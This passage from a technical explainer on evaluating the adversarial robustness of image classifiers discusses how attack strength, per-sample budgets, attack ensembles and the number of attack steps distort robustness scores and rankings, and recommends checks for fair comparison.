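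If the evaluator also scores A with the weak attack, A still gets 7/7, because the attack finds no perturbations smaller than those it found before. A stronger attack can break A within A's own budget, because the budget on each of the seven pictures is 1.8 times A's true distance. On picture 1, for example, the true distance is 2 and the budget is 3.6.

| Attack that sets the budgets | Attack that scores the models | Score of A | Score of B |
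|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | 7/7 | 3/7 |
| Doubles A's distances | The same attack | 7/7 | 1/7 |
| Doubles A's distances | Exact | 0/7 | 1/7 |

A perfect second attack breaks A on every picture where k_A is at least 1/c. With c = 0.9, the first attack has to be wrong by only about 11 per cent for this to happen, while with c = 0.5 it has to be wrong by a factor of two. A's score in the second test therefore measures the first attack's accuracy rather than A's robustness, because it is the share of pictures on which k_A stayed below 1/c.

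A smaller c makes A less likely to fail in this way, but it doesn't protect the other models' scores. Under the normal model with s = 0.5, doubling the reference's distances lowers an equally robust model's score from 58 to 12 per cent at c = 0.9, and from 92 to 50 per cent at c = 0.5.

The attack may overstate B's distances too, by a factor k_B. If the evaluator scores B with those measured distances, B appears to survive when

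d_B(x) / d_A(x) > c × k_A / k_B

If both factors are equal, they cancel, and B gets the same score as it would with exact distances. B's score is therefore distorted only when the errors are unequal.

With a fixed budget, equal errors don't cancel. If the attack doubles both models' measured distances, A's robust accuracy at 5/255 rises from 4/8 to 6/8 and B's from 5/8 to 7/8. Unequal errors can also reverse the order, since A leads by 6/8 to 5/8 if the attack doubles only A's distances. B's score is still correct in that case, but with a reference-based budget, A's error would also affect B's score. The same error distorts the paired win rate, raising A's wins from three to five of the six shared pictures.

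### The same attack can be weaker on one model than on another

Most white-box attacks follow the gradient, which describes how the model's output responds to a small change in each input value. If the gradient is almost zero or points in an unhelpful direction, the attack can stall even when a small change to the input would fool the model. Using the same attack on every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

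*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) reports that one defended model kept 32.32 per cent accuracy under the PGD attack its designers had used, but 8.16 per cent under AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size, and 0.71 per cent under FAB, a minimum-norm attack. If this model were the reference, an evaluator using the original attack would greatly overstate many of its distances.

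Zimmermann and colleagues propose a way to detect such failures. For each picture, they replace the model's last layer with a simple two-way classifier. They train this classifier to separate slightly altered copies of the picture from copies altered by the full ε. The classifier labels the fully altered copies differently from the original, so at least one successful change exists within ε. An attack that can't find one is too weak to support a claim that the original model is robust.

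They applied the test to 13 published defences, requiring the attack to succeed on at least 95 per cent of pictures. The original evaluations of 11 defences failed the test. In one case the attack found a successful change on only 4 per cent of pictures, because the evaluation code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 brought the test score to 100 per cent. The same correction cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15 per cent to at most 1 per cent.

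Passing the test doesn't prove that an attack is strong. One flawed evaluation passed even though it called the attack incorrectly, to move pictures away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one. On some misclassified pictures, the attack therefore corrected the model's mistake. The test couldn't reveal this because its modified classifier makes no mistakes on clean pictures. The test can also be too easy, so Zimmermann and colleagues compare the attack with random guessing within the same perturbation budget.

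### How close does an attack come to the smallest change?

AttackBench measures how much larger an attack's perturbations are than the smallest ones known. To find these, Cinà and colleagues ran many attacks on the same models and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each picture. They limited each attack to 2,000 queries per picture, counting both the forward passes that compute the model's output and the backward passes that compute gradients. A limit on steps would have been unfair because attacks make different numbers of queries per step.

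Cinà and colleagues then compare the area under the robustness curve from a single attack with the area under the curve from the best distances:

optimality = (clean accuracy × L − area for the attack) / (clean accuracy × L − area for the best distances)

Here L is the smallest budget at which every picture is misclassified, judging by the best distances. Optimality is 100 per cent if the attack matches the best distance on every picture, and zero if it finds no successful change smaller than L.

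For model A in the eight-picture example, L is 12. An attack that doubled every distance would have an optimality of 38 per cent, and one that overstated every distance by 10 per cent would have an optimality of 91 per cent. Even the 10 per cent error would use up almost all the safety margin in a budget with c = 0.9, since 0.9 × 1.1 is 0.99.

The benchmark covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Cinà and colleagues ran all of them on five CIFAR-10 models, under the norm that each implementation supports, and 35 on four ImageNet models. No attack reached 100 per cent on average. The best results were:

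| Norm | Best single attack, CIFAR-10 | Best single attack, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | 93.2% | 98.0% |
| ℓ2 | 92.9% | 98.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 97.6% | 99.2% |

An attack's implementation can affect the results as much as the choice of attack. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original AutoPGD code had an optimality of 90.9 per cent, while the version in the ART library had about 26 per cent. ART makes five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its queries before trying smaller budgets. Under ℓ2 on ImageNet, the original code had an optimality of only 36.2 per cent, compared with 95.9 per cent for the version in another library, AdvLib, which tries to increase a different measure of the model's error.

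An attack can also succeed on nearly every picture and still measure distances poorly. One implementation of DeepFool eventually fooled the models on 98.3 per cent of pictures under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, but its optimality was 46.8 per cent because the changes it found were often much larger than necessary. A high success rate therefore does not show that an attack's distances are suitable for setting budgets.

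Limited software support also makes it harder to run fixed-budget attacks with per-sample budgets. Of the libraries Cinà and colleagues tested, only AdvLib supported a separate ε for each image. A minimum-norm attack avoids this problem.

The averages in the table don't show whether an attack works equally well on two particular models. To judge a comparison between them, we need the attack's optimality on each. Even then, the best known distances are only upper bounds on the true minimum distances.

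### Combining attacks

Since different attacks work best on different pictures, an evaluator can run several and keep the smallest distance found for each picture. *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, describes a way to divide a limited number of queries among the attacks. Scionis and colleagues start with a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks, including an adaptation of AutoPGD that adjusts the perturbation size during a single run. They also run versions of the attacks that start from random points or aim at particular wrong labels.

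Their algorithm starts with no queries assigned and repeatedly gives more to whichever attack adds the most average optimality per extra query, until it has assigned 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per picture. For ℓ∞, the 4,000-query combination gives 800 queries to FMN and 3,200 to variants of AutoPGD. Together, the smallest distances found for each picture give the whole robustness curve.

Scionis and colleagues used 17 robust models to choose the combinations and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 pictures per model. They compared them with AutoAttack, whose curve they estimated by running it at about ten budgets and joining the points. Averaged over the 13 models, optimality in per cent was:

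| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.9 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.6 |

These figures don't measure the gain over a single attack, because AutoAttack is itself a combination of attacks. AttackBench gives a rough idea of that gain. Combining all its attacks would raise optimality to 100 per cent by definition, about 2 to 7 points above the best single attack on CIFAR-10 and up to 2 points above it on ImageNet.

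The comparison with AutoAttack also somewhat favours the new combinations, because the best known distances used as the standard come from the same pool of attacks as the combinations. Robust accuracy at a fixed budget avoids this problem, and the combinations have a smaller advantage on that measure. At 12,000 queries, they lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack under ℓ2 and 0.6 points more under ℓ1. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points.

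These averages hide differences between models. Under ℓ2, one ImageNet model's robust accuracy was 20.3 per cent with AutoAttack and 15.5 per cent with the 12,000-query combination. For one CIFAR-10 model, both gave 7.4 per cent. AutoAttack therefore overstated the ImageNet model's robustness by at least 4.8 points but had no detectable error on the CIFAR-10 model.

In one case, unequal error changed a ranking even though both models faced the same attacks and the same query limit. Scionis and colleagues rank models by the area under each curve, as a percentage of the area obtained by taking the largest distance that any model has on each picture. Under ℓ0, two CIFAR-10 models changed places as the number of queries grew:

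| Model | Score, 4,000 queries | Score, 12,000 queries | Optimality, 4,000 queries | Optimality, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C15, trained against ℓ0 changes | 60.3 | 56.8 | 91.1% | 98.2% |
| C8, trained against ℓ1 changes | 59.8 | 63.4 | 96.8% | 99.4% |

At 4,000 queries, the attacks overstated C15's distances more than C8's, so C15 scored slightly higher. At 12,000 queries, C15 scored more than six points lower than C8. C8's score rose because the shared area in the denominator shrank, not because C8 became harder to fool.

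Such reversals were uncommon in this study. It ranked the models once for each combination of norm and dataset, and six of the eight rankings kept the same order at all three query limits. However, the pool contains only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't faithfully evaluate models that hide their gradients. The rankings could therefore be stable even if all the attacks share the same error on such a model.

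An evaluator can save queries by rejecting a new model if its curve at 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve at 12,000, because more queries can only lower the new model's curve further. This settles the comparison at 12,000 queries, but it doesn't prove that the established model is truly more robust, because a better attack might lower its curve too.

### More steps against the same perturbation size

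The number of steps an attack takes can matter greatly for models without a defence. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, studied 42 standard vision encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. They added a simple classifier to each encoder and tested them all on the same 994 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. By "budget" they mean the number of attack steps. They used the same perturbation budget, ε, for every encoder and picture, with an ℓ2 size of 0.25 in the main tests.

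One study compared 10 steps of PGD with 200, using five starts for each of two step sizes in both cases. The encoder ViT-B/16 kept its correct answer on 60.1 per cent of the images after 10 steps, but on only 8.4 per cent after 200. DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 points. If ViT-B/16 led DINO by less than 49.7 points after 10 steps, it would trail after 200. Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points.

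Survival after 10 steps did not predict which encoders would lose the most (its rank correlation with the loss was −0.006). Huang and colleagues found that a quantity they call drift predicted the loss much better, with a correlation of 0.811.

To calculate drift, they start with the margin, the model's output for the correct class minus its output for the class that came second on the clean picture. They use the gradient to predict how far the margin could fall within ε if the model were linear. They then measure how far it actually falls after a single step and after 10 steps. The drift is

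drift = (fall after 10 steps − fall after one step) / predicted fall

Suppose the margin is 3 and the predicted fall is 2. If one step lowers the margin by 1.5 and 10 steps lower it by 2.5, the drift is 0.5 and the picture is still classified correctly, with a margin of 0.5. If 200 steps lower the margin by 3.2, the picture is misclassified. A large drift means that changing direction after the first step made the attack much more effective, so running it for more steps may lower the margin further.

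Drift also predicted the losses in 11 encoders outside the original group (0.882) and under ℓ∞ changes (0.819). It could help an evaluator decide where to spend more computing time, since the 200-step attacks took 41 GPU-hours and the 10-step ones about 2. If an evaluator could retest only 11 of the 42 encoders, choosing those with the largest drift would find 11 of the 17 that lost at least 20 points, compared with five if the evaluator chose those with the highest survival.

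A 200-step attack can miss a change that exists. Huang and colleagues continued the attack to 500 steps on five encoders. The extra steps broke 27.9 per cent of the surviving pictures that had a large drift and a first step that fell far short of the prediction. They broke none of the 478 survivors with low values on both measures.

We shouldn't expect models trained for robustness to collapse as much as ViT-B/16 did. Huang and colleagues tested four such encoders, and none lost accuracy between 10 and 200 steps. But an ℓ2 change of 0.25 is very small for these models, whose margins were far larger relative to the predicted fall, so the result doesn't show how they would behave at budgets where they begin to fail.

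Nobody seems to have used these encoders as references for per-sample budgets, but the results suggest that a 10-step search would put ViT-B/16's distance above 0.25 on about half of the pictures where a 200-step search puts it at or below 0.25. For DINO ViT-S/16, the figure would be only about 2 per cent. A 10-step attack would therefore inflate budgets on many more pictures if the reference were ViT-B/16 than if it were DINO ViT-S/16.

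### Checking for unequal attack error

An evaluator can reduce these errors by running several different attacks on every model and keeping the smallest distance for each picture. At least one attack should work without gradients, because gradient-based attacks can all fail on the same model. Running the test by Zimmermann and colleagues on each model would help identify where an attack is too weak.

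Every model, including the reference, should also get the same attacks, starts and limit on queries per picture, not just the same number of steps. The number of queries actually used may still differ. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 queries per picture under ℓ∞, with the highest counts on the most robust models. The difference is harmless if the attack stops because it has already succeeded at a fixed ε, but a minimum-norm attack has to keep looking for a smaller change.

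Equal effort is only a starting point, as C15 and C8 show. The evaluator should keep doubling the query limit for all the models until the distances barely change for any of them. Giving extra queries to only some models could decide a close ranking, because extra queries for the reference can only shrink its budgets, which helps the other models, and extra queries for the others can only lower their scores.

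One attack run should set the budgets and another should score the models, preferably with a different attack. If the same run does both, overstated distances on the reference stay hidden. With separate runs and c below 1, if the reference classifies a picture correctly before the attack but gets it wrong within its budget, the first run overstated that picture's distance by a factor of at least 1/c. The evaluator should then replace that distance with the smaller one from the second run, recalculate the budget and score every model again. In the eight-picture example, this brings the scores back from 0/7 and 1/7 to 7/7 and 3/7, which removes the attack error but not A's advantage from setting the budgets.

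Finally, the evaluator should publish the ranking at two or more levels of attack strength, with each model's score and the number of queries at each level. For per-sample budgets, it helps to strengthen the two attacks one at a time. Strengthening the scoring attack with the budgets fixed shows which models scored well only because that attack was weak. If the evaluator instead strengthens the attack that sets the budgets, the change in scores shows how much of the other models' apparent weakness came from overstated distances on the reference model.
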